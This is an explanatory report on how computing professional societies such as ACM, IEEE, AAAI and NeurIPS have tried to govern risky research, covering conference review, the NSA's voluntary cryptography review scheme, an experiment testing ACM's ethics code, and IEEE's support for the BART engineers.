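# The track record of computing professional societies in governing risky research

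## What can a computing society do about risky research?

Computing, like medicine and engineering, has professional societies, which are voluntary associations of people in an occupation that publish research, run conferences and write down what members owe the public. Some of them have also tried to govern risky research, meaning research that may harm people while it is going on, or whose published results or tools could be used to cause harm. These efforts are a form of self-governance, in which a community sets and enforces its own rules without any law compelling it to. The societies have tried ethics codes, inspection of manuscripts before publication, statements of social impact, ethics reviewers, expert panels and technical standards. It is an open question whether these measures change what researchers do or only what they write.

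The question is now also relevant to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which only a few companies build. Much of the restraint on those companies comes from self-governance, which computing societies have practiced for longer.

### The four main bodies

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) describes itself as the world's largest computing society. *New role* (Crick, 2026), by ACM's newly elected secretary and treasurer, reports 103,009 members in fiscal 2025, more than half of them outside the United States. ACM has 37 special interest groups, each covering a branch of computing, and sponsors 250 conferences and workshops a year. A 16-member council governs the society. Three of its officers, including the president, are directly elected for two-year terms, and a salaried chief executive took over in August 2026 (ACM, 2026). ACM mainly controls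 the channels through which research becomes known: journals, conference proceedings and the Digital Library that stores them. It also has a code of ethics, which it revised in 2018 for the first time since 1992 (ACM, 2018).

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is about five times as large, with over 533,000 members in more than 190 countries, though many are electrical engineers who do no computing research. Its major boards, which cover areas such as publications and education, report to a board of directors. IEEE sponsors more than 2,000 conferences and events. It also maintains over 1,100 technical standards, and none of the other bodies has a standards operation of that size.

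The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a nonprofit scientific society founded in 1979, covers only one field. Under its bylaws, members elect twelve councillors, who run the association together with its officers. Its main instrument is its annual conference. *We Survived! Program Chair Reflections from Running a Massive AAAI-26 Conference* (Jenkins and Taylor, 2026) reports nearly 26,000 papers from around 70,000 authors.

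NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is a yearly machine-learning conference owned by a foundation and organised by volunteers. It is not strictly a society, but it governs research in the same way as the other three, by deciding what to publish and on what terms. NeurIPS's *Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation Board 2026* (2026) lists fifteen board members. Eight work for companies, including four at Google or its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. The body that writes the rules is therefore less separate from the industry that does much of the research than one might expect of a society.

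### Why conferences matter more than journals

In most sciences, a conference talk previews work that is later published in a journal. In computing, the conference paper is usually the publication. It is full-length and peer-reviewed, and for most purposes, including hiring, it counts as the final version. This is partly because conferences have fixed dates and give authors an answer within months, and partly because they attract attention. NeurIPS (2026) invited 88 papers that journals had already accepted to appear at its conference as well, so that they would "get increased visibility". This is a small piece of evidence that conferences matter more, since few authors would need to present at one if journals were the main venue.

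Whoever sets the conditions for publishing at a leading conference therefore has some control over work that researchers' careers depend on. How much control they have depends on the details of the review cycle.

One example is the AAAI conference of February 2027, whose timetable AAAI (2026) has published. Authors submitted full papers by 28 July 2026 without their names, because authors and reviewers should not know each other's identities. Three reviewers read each paper. Papers with sufficiently poor reviews were rejected on 24 September, and their authors had no chance to respond. The remaining papers went to additional reviewers, for up to five reviews in all. Authors then had a week in October to correct factual mistakes and answer questions. Reviewers then discussed each paper among themselves, and final decisions came on 30 November. Authors whose papers are accepted submit a final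 version in December and present it in February.

Other conferences vary the steps but use the same basic structure. The reviewers are volunteers who advise rather than decide. They report to area chairs, who work under senior area chairs and finally the programme chairs, who are responsible for the whole selection. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), 20,518 reviewers handled 21,575 submissions to the main track, and the chairs accepted 5,290 of them, or 24.52 percent. Any ethical question about a paper has to go through this same process, usually because one reviewer notices a possible problem and raises an ethics flag.

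Authors can submit the other three quarters to another conference. In its handbook for authors and reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) forbids sending a paper to two places at once, but sending it to one after the other is normal. NeurIPS also tells reviewers not to look for a paper's earlier reviews. This is a sensible rule meant to protect anonymity, but it means that a second conference may never learn why the first rejected the paper. Both NeurIPS and AAAI also let authors post a preprint, an unreviewed public copy, before or during review, so a paper that the chairs refuse in the autumn may have been online since the spring.

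### What each lever can reach

A society's strongest power is to accept or refuse papers. This power applies to everyone who submits, whether or not they belong to the society and whether they work for a university or a company. NeurIPS explicitly refuses research "whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems" and reserves the right to reject other work that violates its code of ethics. It may also withdraw a paper's published status, tell the authors' employers, and pass names to sister conferences.

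Peer review cannot affect work that nobody submits. A company can describe a new model on its own website, or not describe it at all, without a reviewer's consent. Peer review also comes late. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) point out in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* that authors have finished the research by the time they submit it. An institutional review board (IRB), by contrast, is a university or hospital committee that must approve research on human subjects before it starts.

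A society can also discipline its members. AAAI's council may suspend or expel a member by a two-thirds vote, after written notice and a hearing. ACM hears complaints against members under its ethics code, and its penalties include barring them from volunteer positions. The comparable sanction can end a doctor's or lawyer's career, because the law requires a licence to practise and the profession has a say in who keeps it. A move in the United States to license software engineers failed, and computing work generally requires no licence, so a programmer expelled from ACM can keep working.

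The societies are willing to act against some kinds of misconduct. AAAI's examples of punishable violations include plagiarism, near-duplicate submissions and attempts to manipulate the review system, and in 2025 the NeurIPS chairs overturned decisions in 11 cases where a co-author had grossly neglected their own reviewing duties. Organisers can find evidence of these offences in their own records. It is much harder to establish from the documents a chair has whether an experiment put strangers at risk or whether a published method will help a fraudster.

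Standards reach further into industry because they apply to products as well as papers. Manufacturers follow IEEE's best-known standard, the one behind Wi-Fi, without any policing because a device that departs from it will not connect to other devices. A standard on the ethical design of software has no such built-in incentive, so a company can ignore it without consequence until a customer, a regulator or a court requires it.

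A society can also speak publicly. ACM publishes policy statements and briefs for legislators. AAAI convened a panel on the future of AI research whose report, according to Association Adviser's *Collaborative AI Conversations* (2026), drew on 25 researchers and a survey with 475 respondents. Public statements can reach anyone, including governments and the companies that no conference can refuse, but they don't oblige anyone to act. AAAI is also a charity under American tax law, so its bylaws bar it from taking part in election campaigns and from making lobbying a substantial part of its activities.

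### Harm during research and harm from its results

Two different things can go wrong with a risky project, and the levers above work differently on each.

Research can hurt people while it is under way. Prunkl and colleagues describe Encore, a 2015 study of internet censorship. The researchers made the browsers of thousands of people around the world try to load various websites, without those people's knowledge or consent, to find out which sites were blocked where. In a country that monitors such requests, those users could have come under suspicion. The committee of SIGCOMM, ACM's networking conference, argued at length and then published the paper with a statement of the ethical concerns at the top.

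Research can also have dangerous results even when conducting it harms nobody. In 2022, drug discovery researchers reported that they had taken software that normally avoids toxic molecules and set it to search for them instead. Within six hours it had generated some 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of the substances and nobody was harmed, but someone else might use the same idea to cause harm. NeurIPS lists their article as further reading for its code of ethics, which has one part on harms from the research process and another on harmful consequences for society.

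Prunkl and colleagues call the first kind of impact "narrow" and use "broad" for an assessment that also covers future uses. Narrow impacts are easier to govern because the people at risk are identifiable, consent practices are established, and many universities already have an IRB. But a conference that refuses a paper like the censorship study cannot undo the exposure and can only discourage the next such study. When the result itself is dangerous, the harm has not yet happened, so refusal could in principle prevent it, provided the authors have not posted the preprint.

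### Four levels of change

A rule can have an effect at four very different levels, and an invented project shows how they differ. Suppose a doctoral student is building a program that can imitate anyone's voice from ten seconds of recorded speech, and the conference she plans to submit to adopts a new ethics rule.

1. **Wording.** She adds a paragraph to the paper saying that criminals could use the program to impersonate people over the telephone. The program is the same as before.
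2. **Procedures and methods.** She asks the people whose recordings she uses for their consent, builds an inaudible marker into the artificial speech, and gives the code only to researchers who identify themselves.
3. **Choice of project.** She drops voice imitation and works on software that detects it.
4. **Direction of the field.** Many laboratories make similar choices. Students, grants and prizes move towards detection, and imitating a voice from a short sample becomes something that respectable groups no longer work on.

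From the first level to the fourth, it becomes steadily harder for an outsider to see that anything has happened and to say why. But a higher level is not necessarily better. A candid paragraph may warn a bank in time, and an abandoned project may have been a useful one. A change at one level also doesn't necessarily lead to a change at the next. The student could write the paragraph every year for a whole career without changing any code.

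### Why effects are hard to measure

Anyone can count wording in published papers. Changes of method are sometimes visible, if the authors describe them or if somebody can compare the paper before and after a reviewer's objection. The third level leaves little evidence, because a student who gives up voice imitation does not publish a paper about it. Even rejected papers are mostly hidden. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers, but releases those of rejected papers only if the authors choose to. If ethics rules work mainly by discouraging bad ideas early, a study of published papers alone will miss most of the benefit and make the rules seem weaker than they are.

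A conference normally applies a new rule to every author from the same deadline, so there is no similar group without the rule to compare them with. NeurIPS runs randomised experiments on its own review process, with IRB approval, and a conference could in principle try out an ethics requirement on half of its authors. Without such a trial, researchers have to compare years that differ in more than the rule. Main-track submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, so the authors in 2025 were to a large extent different people, working on different subjects.

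Public concern makes it hardest to tell whether a rule changed researchers' work. Conferences tend to write ethics rules when newspapers, funders and their own members are worried, and those worries also affect researchers directly. Our student may have read about telephone fraud in the same month that the conference announced its rule. If she then switches to detection, the reason may be the rule, the news or a new grant for detection research. Her published papers would look the same in each case. Interviews can help to separate the causes, though researchers who have changed course have some reason to remember doing so out of conscience.

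## How did computing societies handle cryptography research that worried the NSA?

In the late 1970s, computing societies had to decide what to do about cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes. Until then, the most advanced American work on it had been secret and belonged mostly to the National Security Agency (NSA), which deciphers foreign communications and protects the US government's own. The danger in the new, public research came from its results rather than from the work itself. A foreign government might adopt a new cipher, or learn from a paper that its current one was weak, and the NSA would then lose a source of intelligence.

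In November 1976 an IEEE journal published a paper by Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University that introduced public-key cryptography. With older ciphers, two people had to agree on a secret key before they could exchange encrypted messages. Under the new scheme, anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's published key, but only the recipient has the private key that decrypts it. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found a practical way to do this, now called RSA after their initials. The NSA accepted that Diffie and Hellman had used no classified material, but an internal history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) records that the agency still regarded their technique as classified.

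### The Meyer letter

IEEE planned a symposium on information theory at Cornell University in October 1977, with several cryptography papers on the programme. In July, a member named Joseph Meyer wrote to the staff secretary of IEEE's publications board. American arms export rules covered cryptographic equipment and technical data about it. Meyer argued that IEEE and its authors could therefore face prosecution if they published or presented such work without government approval. He wrote that these technologies "could have more than academic effect". He gave only his home address, but a journalist at *Science* soon discovered that he worked for the NSA.

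The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, who had taken over in the same month, denied that the agency was trying to suppress research. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) concluded that Meyer had written the letter on his own initiative. Johnson (1998) agrees in *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, an official history that the NSA kept secret until 2007. But he adds that Meyer had been pushing the same idea inside the agency, where it was one of several that officials were considering.

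IEEE went ahead with the symposium. Its staff secretary passed the letter to members of the society's information theory group without comment, and the authors asked their universities for legal advice. On MIT's advice, Rivest stopped mailing copies of the RSA paper for a time. Three days before the symposium began, Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that publication would, in his view, be legal, but warned that if a court disagreed, the university could neither pay Hellman's fine nor go to jail for him.

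The lawyer was more worried about Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig. They were not Stanford employees, so the university might have found it harder to justify paying for their defence, and a long court case would do more damage to a new PhD than to a tenured professor. Both at first wanted to present their own papers, but after talking to their families, they agreed to stand on stage while Hellman spoke for them. The government took no action against anyone.

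IEEE thus continued to provide an outlet for the research but left the legal risk largely to the authors and their employers. There is no sign that it tried to judge whether the papers were dangerous, and it's hard to see how it could have, since NSA staff had earlier refused to tell Hellman which topics to avoid when he asked. In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House, in an internal memorandum, that the export rules were unconstitutional where they required scientists to get permission before disclosing their own cryptographic ideas. The memorandum was not binding, so researchers still could not be sure of their legal position.

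### The secrecy orders

The government had firmer legal ground when an inventor applied for a patent. Under a 1951 law, the Patent Office must order an invention kept secret if a defence agency asks. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, describes two such cases. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device by George Davida, a professor of electrical engineering and computer science. Six months later the Patent Office told Davida that he faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed the device's principles to anyone except federal agents. It did not say why, how long the order would last, or whether he could appeal. Three engineers in Seattle who hoped to sell an inexpensive voice scrambler received a similar order.

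The government withdrew both orders after public protests, Davida's in June 1978 and the Seattle engineers' in October. Most of the pressure in Davida's case came from his university's chancellor and the press. The episode also gave Davida a personal reason to distrust the compromise that followed.

### The Public Cryptography Study Group

Inman first tried to get a law passed. His lawyers drafted a bill to create a board that could restrict sensitive cryptographic material for up to five years, with prison terms for violators. But Congress and the Carter administration wanted less Pentagon control over trade and research, and Johnson found no evidence that anyone had seriously considered the bill.

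Inman also met with researchers. At the University of California, Berkeley, he spent an hour in what he called "a dialogue of the deaf" with hostile faculty. Then the vice chancellor, Michael Heyman, asked his colleagues what they would do if Inman was telling the truth about the danger. They wanted a broker that both sides could trust. The American Council on Education, a body outside both computing and intelligence, agreed to fill that role and in 1980 set up the Public Cryptography Study Group with money from the National Science Foundation (NSF).

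The group's nine members included university administrators, the NSA's general counsel, and mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by professional societies. The group first considered requiring authors to submit every cryptography paper to the NSA before publication, with the NSA defining what counted as cryptography. The members rejected this partly because they could not tell how much secrecy was needed. None of them had sought a security clearance, so they had to take the agency's account of the danger largely on trust. They also thought researchers would be more likely to cooperate with a voluntary system.

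In January 1981 the group approved a voluntary scheme as a two-year experiment. The NSA would consult the technical societies and then announce which research areas interested it. It would invite authors in those areas to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would promptly return each manuscript with any requests for changes, deletions or delays, and explain them as fully as it could. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by a five-member committee, with two members appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to take part, and they could publish even if the NSA objected.

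The appeal committee was meant to solve the problem that had troubled the study group itself. *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* (Landau, 1983) reports that the committee's members would hold top security clearances, so the NSA could show them why a paper was dangerous without telling the author. Outsiders would have the majority, but the committee's decision would bind neither the NSA nor the author.

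Hellman had come to think the agency had a legitimate concern, and he voted for the scheme. Davida, the only member to vote against it, argued in his minority report that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. He feared that a voluntary scheme would be a first step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that controls were necessary. The NSA, he wrote, should do its job "in the old-fashioned way: stay ahead of others". He also thought restricting research was the greater risk, because banks and companies were sending valuable information over lines that anyone could tap and needed good public research to protect it.

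Davida had some support outside the group from an advisory panel to the NSF, which called the scheme "unnecessary, unprecedented" and likely to harm American research. His fear about compulsion was also reasonable at the time, because the NSA had told the study group that it was still considering legislation. Some members may have accepted the voluntary scheme to avoid a worse one imposed by law.

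### What the societies did with the scheme

ACM printed Denning's *Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group* (1981) in its members' magazine. It then encouraged researchers to send their cryptography papers to the NSA, but did not ask whether they had. The American Mathematical Society gave the NSA even less support, agreeing only to publicise its requests without endorsing them.

The societies helped design the scheme and told their members about it, but they did not refuse papers to enforce it. ACM could have required proof of review before publication, but that would have made the scheme compulsory in practice, which the study group had just rejected. ACM would also have been enforcing the judgement of an agency whose reasons it could not examine. Its restraint is understandable, but it left ACM with no way of knowing how many authors complied.

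### How many papers the NSA reviewed

Wallerstein reports that by 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and judged that two had implications for national security. In both cases the agency and the authors settled the matter to everyone's satisfaction. Landau counts 35 papers over roughly the same period, but she also reports two problem papers and describes the NSA's suggested changes as minor.

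Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, wrote that the voluntary system had failed, quoting a 1982 book by the journalist James Bamford that said researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. The numbers don't fit that description very well. Wallerstein puts the field's total output at fewer than 100 papers a year, so the 46 papers submitted to the NSA in one to two years would be at least a fifth of it and perhaps half. That is a respectable share for a voluntary request, though far from the uniform review that the NSA wanted. Some of those papers might have gone to the NSA even without the request, since MIT already routinely sent it all its cryptography research.

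Bamford was writing when the scheme had barely started, and participation grew afterwards. Landau's *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* reports that researchers had submitted more than 500 papers by January 1988. The NSA no longer gave exact figures for its objections, saying only that it had asked for changes in "a small number". At least one researcher had agreed to the agency's request not to publish a piece of work. This is the clearest evidence that the scheme ever kept a result out of print, and the public has no way to tell whether the result was dangerous.

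Accounts conflict on whether the scheme ended. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. But the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes the procedure as still in effect and reports few requests for changes and no apparent long-term chilling of academic research. Both could be true if authors gradually stopped sending papers and nobody formally closed the scheme. The council's finding is less independent than it looks, because it relies on a 1994 report whose lead author was Landau.

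### Did review discourage research?

The early figures show little sign of a chilling effect. Landau found that cryptology proposals to the NSF rose by ten percent in the first two years, the same as in other areas of theoretical computer science, although she thought two years too short for a firm conclusion. By 1988 some researchers still felt that even voluntary submission had a chilling effect, but the tension of the late 1970s had largely gone. Johnson likewise concluded that the threat to free speech had been more imagined than real. His employment by the NSA is a reason for caution, but he was writing a secret history for colleagues and had no need to reassure the public.

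By then the NSA had also appeared to take the researchers' side. In 1986 Shamir and two colleagues at Israel's Weizmann Institute applied for an American patent on a way for people to prove their identity without revealing the secret code that identifies them. They presented the work at conferences that summer and submitted a paper to an ACM conference. In January 1987, at the US Army's request, the Patent Office ordered them to keep it secret. Shamir wrote to the conference's programme committee that it was now supposed to destroy its copies of the paper, and asked for advice. Committee members told colleagues, who telephoned the NSA, as did a reporter from the *New York Times*. The government withdrew the order within two days. The NSA would not comment, but when Shamir gave his talk to about 300 people in May, he thanked "the NSA guys" for their help behind the scenes.

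The NSA had other ways to influence research besides the review scheme, which may help explain why it asked for so little. It also reviewed grant proposals for the NSF. In 1980 it objected to one by Adleman and offered to fund the work itself, which raised fears that it might classify the results. The NSF did fund Adleman, but on condition that he report any result that might need classification and delay publication for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it. This condition was binding, unlike anything in the study group's scheme. At least one scientist turned down an NSF grant for fear of NSA control. The agency also influenced the national encryption standard, persuading IBM, which designed it, to accept a shorter key that made the cipher easier to break.

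### Why voluntary review was workable

Wallerstein doubted that other fields could copy the arrangement. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and they produced fewer than 100 papers a year. NeurIPS now receives more than two hundred times as many. The NSA was also an unusually well-qualified reviewer. It employed some of the best cryptographers in the world and used cryptography every day, so it could tell a harmless theorem from a harmful one. Problem papers were also rare, so the agency could leave nearly every author alone. If it had objected to a third of the papers, authors would probably have stopped sending them.

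Even under these conditions, the NSA was not satisfied. It worried about setting a precedent, and about reviewing a paper for security while a journal was already reviewing it for publication. It most feared a "blockbuster", a paper with a radical breakthrough that might slip through the system and do serious damage. It expected the risk to grow as more people entered the field.

A voluntary scheme is least reliable for the most important papers, because researchers who make a breakthrough have the strongest reason to announce it quickly. Hellman pointed out that researchers who were barred from publishing would "give 100 talks" first, and Shamir's team had lectured in Israel, Europe and the United States before any order arrived. The two biggest breakthroughs of the period, public-key cryptography and RSA, were in print before the scheme existed. An earlier scheme might not have stopped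 RSA either. The NSA had reviewed and approved the NSF grant that Rivest later used to develop it, and according to the agency's internal history, his proposal was too general for anyone to spot the threat. A conference's volunteer reviewers are unlikely to do better than expert reviewers who had a strong motive to spot the most consequential idea in a small field and still missed it.

### Was openness the right choice?

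Inman later concluded that publication did less damage than he had feared. Foreign governments and companies were slow to adopt the new methods, so the NSA lost less intelligence than it had projected. He also came to share Hellman's worry about weak protection for private computers, and cited the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter jet. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that if he faced the decision again, he would ask how quickly researchers could make good encryption available. Public-key methods have since become the basis of internet security. On this evidence, IEEE was right to hold its symposium.

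This does not show that voluntary review was a mistake, because the two policies mostly applied to different papers. The major ideas of 1976 and 1977 reached the public under the policy of openness, while review dealt with the hundreds of more ordinary papers that followed, with little inconvenience to their authors. The benefits of review to national security are much harder to identify. No public source identifies a secret that it protected, though the NSA would have had good reason not to disclose one. Review clearly gave the agency an early look at public research and gave both sides a reason to keep talking.

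Hellman does not think the outcome proves that he decided well. He recalled that during the dispute he had stopped asking what was right and thought about the impact he could have. Years later, he watched a documentary in which Manhattan Project scientists tried to explain why they had kept building the atomic bomb after Germany's defeat. They had decided what they wanted to do and then found reasons for it, and he recognised that he had done the same. Hellman still thinks he would have done most of the same things, but because the result "could have been something as bad as inventing nuclear weapons", he vowed never to make a decision that way again.

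## Do the ACM and IEEE ethics codes change behaviour?

The NSA's review scheme dealt with papers researchers had already written. An ethics code could influence researchers earlier, while they are still deciding what to build, and it needs no reviewer with a security clearance. But it depends on people knowing what it contains and following it when nobody is checking.

ACM adopted guidelines for professional conduct in 1966 and a formal code in 1972, according to Help Net Security's *Capturing the conscience of the computing profession*. The 1972 code included disciplinary rules, much like a bar association's code for lawyers. ACM moved away from that model in 1992, when it adopted 24 short principles with explanations, mainly to help members make their own decisions.

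When the next revision began, Communications of the ACM listed the revision's aims, which included guiding decisions and educating the public and future professionals. An international task force put several drafts out for comment. One question was whether to write "must" or "should", and *ACM Code of Ethics*, in Communications of the ACM, devoted a section to it. The drafters mostly chose "should", and ACM's council adopted the revised code on 22 June 2018.

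ACM has since set up a presidential task force on the code. In the *Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics*, Wolf told the council in 2024 that his committee, which looks after the code, was ready to lead and assist the task force. ACM had published no new version by June 2026, when it still described the code as updated in 2018 (ACM, 2026). The current text therefore predates today's chatbots and AI agents, and it mentions machine learning in only one sentence.

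### What the codes ask of researchers

ACM (2018) tells members to avoid harm, which it defines as negative consequences, "especially when those consequences are significant and unjust". Members should consider the effects on everyone concerned before they act. They must undo or reduce accidental harm as far as possible, and make sure that any harm a system is meant to cause is ethically justified.

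The same principle requires members to speak up if they notice that a system could be dangerous. If their superiors ignore the warning, they may have to blow the whistle, but only after assessing the situation carefully, because a mistaken report can also do harm. In the previous version of the code, ACM suggested asking other computing professionals for advice first.

Another principle is that members should assess the risks of systems thoroughly and take "extraordinary care" with machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers should reassess it often while it is in use, or not deploy it. A principle on security adds that where misuse or harm is predictable or unavoidable, "the best option may be to not implement the system".

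These rules are mostly about building and deploying systems and are much less help with publishing results. For the doctoral student whose program can imitate anyone's voice, the sentence about predictable misuse is a reason not to build it. But if she has already built it, no principle covers whether to publish the method, and one encourages sharing technical knowledge with the public. ACM warns that the code is "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems" and expects members to weigh the principles against each other.

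ACM's worked examples come closer to research. In one fictional case, Quinn, a member of a medical research team, has built software that links anonymous genetic results, clinical diagnoses and social media posts, and wants to release the code so that outsiders can look for bugs. The team's ethics board has approved the study, but may lack the technical knowledge to see that releasing the code amounts to releasing the merged data. ACM's advice is to consult the board again before any release, and to consider giving the code only to people who request it, under restricted terms. A team that took this advice would change its methods as well as the wording of its paper.

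The code leaves a lot of room for judgement, as a second example shows. A web host shelters criminals and ignores every request to stop, so security companies and government organisations write a destructive worm to attack its network. ACM concludes that this can be consistent with the code, as long as the worm's creators take precautions to protect everyone else. Another reader could easily apply the same principles and reach the opposite conclusion.

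IEEE's code is much shorter than ACM's, with ten commitments and no worked examples. Members agree to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" and to disclose promptly anything that might endanger the public or the environment. They also promise to improve public understanding of new technologies, "including intelligent systems", and to support colleagues who follow the code. The code does not cover how to assess the risks of a research project or when to withhold a result.

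### An experiment with ACM's code

ACM calls its code a basis for ethical decision-making. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this claim in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* by showing people the code and then asking them to make decisions. They recruited 63 students from a third-year software engineering course, who earned extra credit for taking part. They also paid a survey company $4,000 to find American software developers with at least five years' experience, and 105 of these developers completed the study.

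To find realistic dilemmas, the researchers first interviewed colleagues, but people had trouble remembering their own ethical decisions or were uncomfortable discussing them. So the researchers turned to a question-and-answer website for programmers and sorted 82 posts about ethics into six groups, such as collecting users' data and the responsibility to report a problem. From these posts and an older study they wrote 21 short scenarios. They tried them on nine graduate students and kept 11, generally preferring those on which the students disagreed, since a code can't improve an answer that everyone already gives.

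Each participant imagined having just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the others that the backbone was ACM's code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read the 11 vignettes in random order, and for each one chose one of two actions or said they were unsure.

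One vignette resembled a dispute between Uber and the self-driving car company Waymo, in which an engineer had taken code home. Participants chose between copying data to a personal hard drive to keep working at home and staying late at the office. Another vignette resembled the Volkswagen diesel scandal and concerned software that would cheat a test.

The code had no observed effect. There was no statistically significant difference between the two groups' answers on any of the 11 vignettes, among either students or professionals. The result was the same when the researchers left out two students who had barely looked at the code. The answers about the cheating software are especially discouraging, because the published counts imply that 42 of the 105 professionals would have written it, including 21 of the 49 who had seen the code and 21 of the 56 who had not.

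News stories may have had more influence. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when the researchers asked afterwards would have written the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may learn more from seeing how their decisions resemble notorious cases. This is reasonable, but the comparison was not randomised, and students who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways that make them more careful.

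### Could the study have missed an effect?

A study of this size can reliably detect only fairly large effects. The table uses a standard calculation to show the smallest effect the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting on a single vignette. A standardised difference is the gap between two groups' average answers divided by the typical spread of the answers. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The last column gives the smallest detectable effect in percentage points, for a question on which the comparison group splits evenly between two answers.

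| Participants | Saw the code | Did not see it | Smallest detectable standardised difference | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 29 | 34 | 0.71 | 35 points |
| Professionals | 49 | 56 | 0.55 | 27 points |
| Both together | 78 | 90 | 0.43 | 22 points |

The bottom row, with about 84 people in each group, overstates the study's ability to detect an effect, because the researchers tested students and professionals separately, in smaller groups. They also corrected for running 11 tests, which made any single difference harder to confirm. The experiment would probably have missed an effect as small as a code changing the decision of one developer in ten, even though a code with that effect would be well worth having.

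The counts show faint signs of such an effect. On the vignette about the responsibility to report, 74 percent of all participants who had seen the code chose the more popular answer, against 62 percent of those who had not. On the vignette about users' data, the figures were 56 and 42 percent. Both gaps are in the same direction among students and professionals. But with 11 vignettes, one or two gaps of this size could easily arise by chance. The researchers also tested only whether the groups answered differently and did not grade the answers, so a shift towards the popular choice is not necessarily an improvement.

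Some features of the design made an effect harder to find. The comparison group had just read that their new employer had strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured what the code adds to a general appeal to ethics. On the Waymo vignette, 147 of the 168 participants chose to stay late, which left little room for the code to make a difference. A few minutes' reading is also a weak substitute for the years of teaching and discussion through which ACM hopes the code will work.

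Other features of the study should have increased the code's effect. Participants read it immediately before making their decisions, and they faced no pressure from deadlines or managers. They were also reporting what they would do, and people tend to describe themselves as more principled than they are. If the code makes no visible difference in these conditions, it is unlikely to make a large one at work. The evidence about risky research is only indirect, because none of the vignettes involved deciding whether to run a dangerous experiment or publish a dangerous result.

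The study also found that only 39 of the 105 professionals and 24 of the 63 students reported having known that ACM had a code of ethics.

Research on codes in other workplaces is mixed. McNamara and colleagues modelled their experiment on a 1998 study of business students, which also found no significant effect. They cite one more study with that result and six that found fewer unethical decisions where a code was present. They also cite a 1996 study of employees who worked with information systems. It found that codes did little to prevent abuses such as breaking into computers and writing viruses, and that a person's tendency to deny responsibility mattered more.

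A 2010 meta-analysis of some 30 years of research, by Jennifer Kish-Gephart and two colleagues, may explain part of the disagreement. They found that merely having a code made no detectable difference to unethical choices in organisations, whereas enforcing one was associated with fewer of them. This fits the experiment, in which participants had no reason to expect consequences for breaking ACM's code. It therefore matters what ACM and IEEE do when somebody breaks their codes.

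### Support for people who object

The experiment did not address one defence of the codes. ACM does not claim that its code works only by changing private choices. It also wants to show students what the profession expects of them, and to encourage members "to resist pressure to act unethically". Cherri Pancake, ACM's president in 2018, wrote in The Conversation's *Programmers need ethics when designing the technologies that influence people's lives* that her favourite reaction to the new code came from a young programmer, who told her, "Now I know what to tell my boss".

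The argument is plausible because a manager may find an employee's refusal harder to dismiss when it rests on a published standard rather than personal opinion. The experiment could not have detected this benefit, since no manager was pressuring anyone. But one programmer's comment shows only that he or she felt better prepared, not that anyone used the code to refuse an order or that the refusal worked.

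Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist and senior figure in ACM, wrote in *I Was Wrong about the Ethics Crisis* (Communications of the ACM) that workers at the largest technology companies, by and large, do not seem to ask themselves hard questions. He quoted the novelist Upton Sinclair's remark that it is difficult to make a man understand something when his salary depends on not understanding it. If Vardi is right, a code will mainly help the few workers who already want to object.

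For those few, it matters whether the society will support them. IEEE faced this question in the 1970s over Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), the new railway around San Francisco, which planned to run its trains under automatic control. Three BART engineers, Holger Hjortsvang, Robert Bruder and Max Blankenzee, came to believe that the control system was unsafe and that nobody was testing it properly. Their managers took little notice, so they went to members of BART's board of directors, one of whom made the matter public. The board sided with the managers, and BART dismissed all three engineers in March 1972.

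The railway opened that September. Three weeks later, a faulty component in the control equipment made a train speed up when it should have slowed down, and the train ran off the end of the track at Fremont, injuring several people. The accident seemed to support the engineers' warnings, but they did not get their jobs back. They sued BART for $875,000.

In January 1975 IEEE submitted a brief to the court, the first time it had intervened in a case of this kind. It argued that an engineer's employment contract includes an unwritten duty to protect public safety, so an employer who dismisses an engineer for fulfilling that duty breaks the contract. If the court had agreed, the ethical duty to put the public first would have gained some legal force, at least in California. But the engineers settled for $75,000 before the trial, so the court never ruled on the argument. In 1978 an IEEE committee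 on the social implications of technology gave the engineers its first award for outstanding service in the public interest.

IEEE did support the engineers, but nearly three years after they were dismissed. It adopted its modern code only at the end of 1974, after the engineers had spoken up, so the case cannot show that a code led them to do so. The case is better evidence that a society can help people who have already decided to object, if it is willing to pay lawyers and antagonise an employer.

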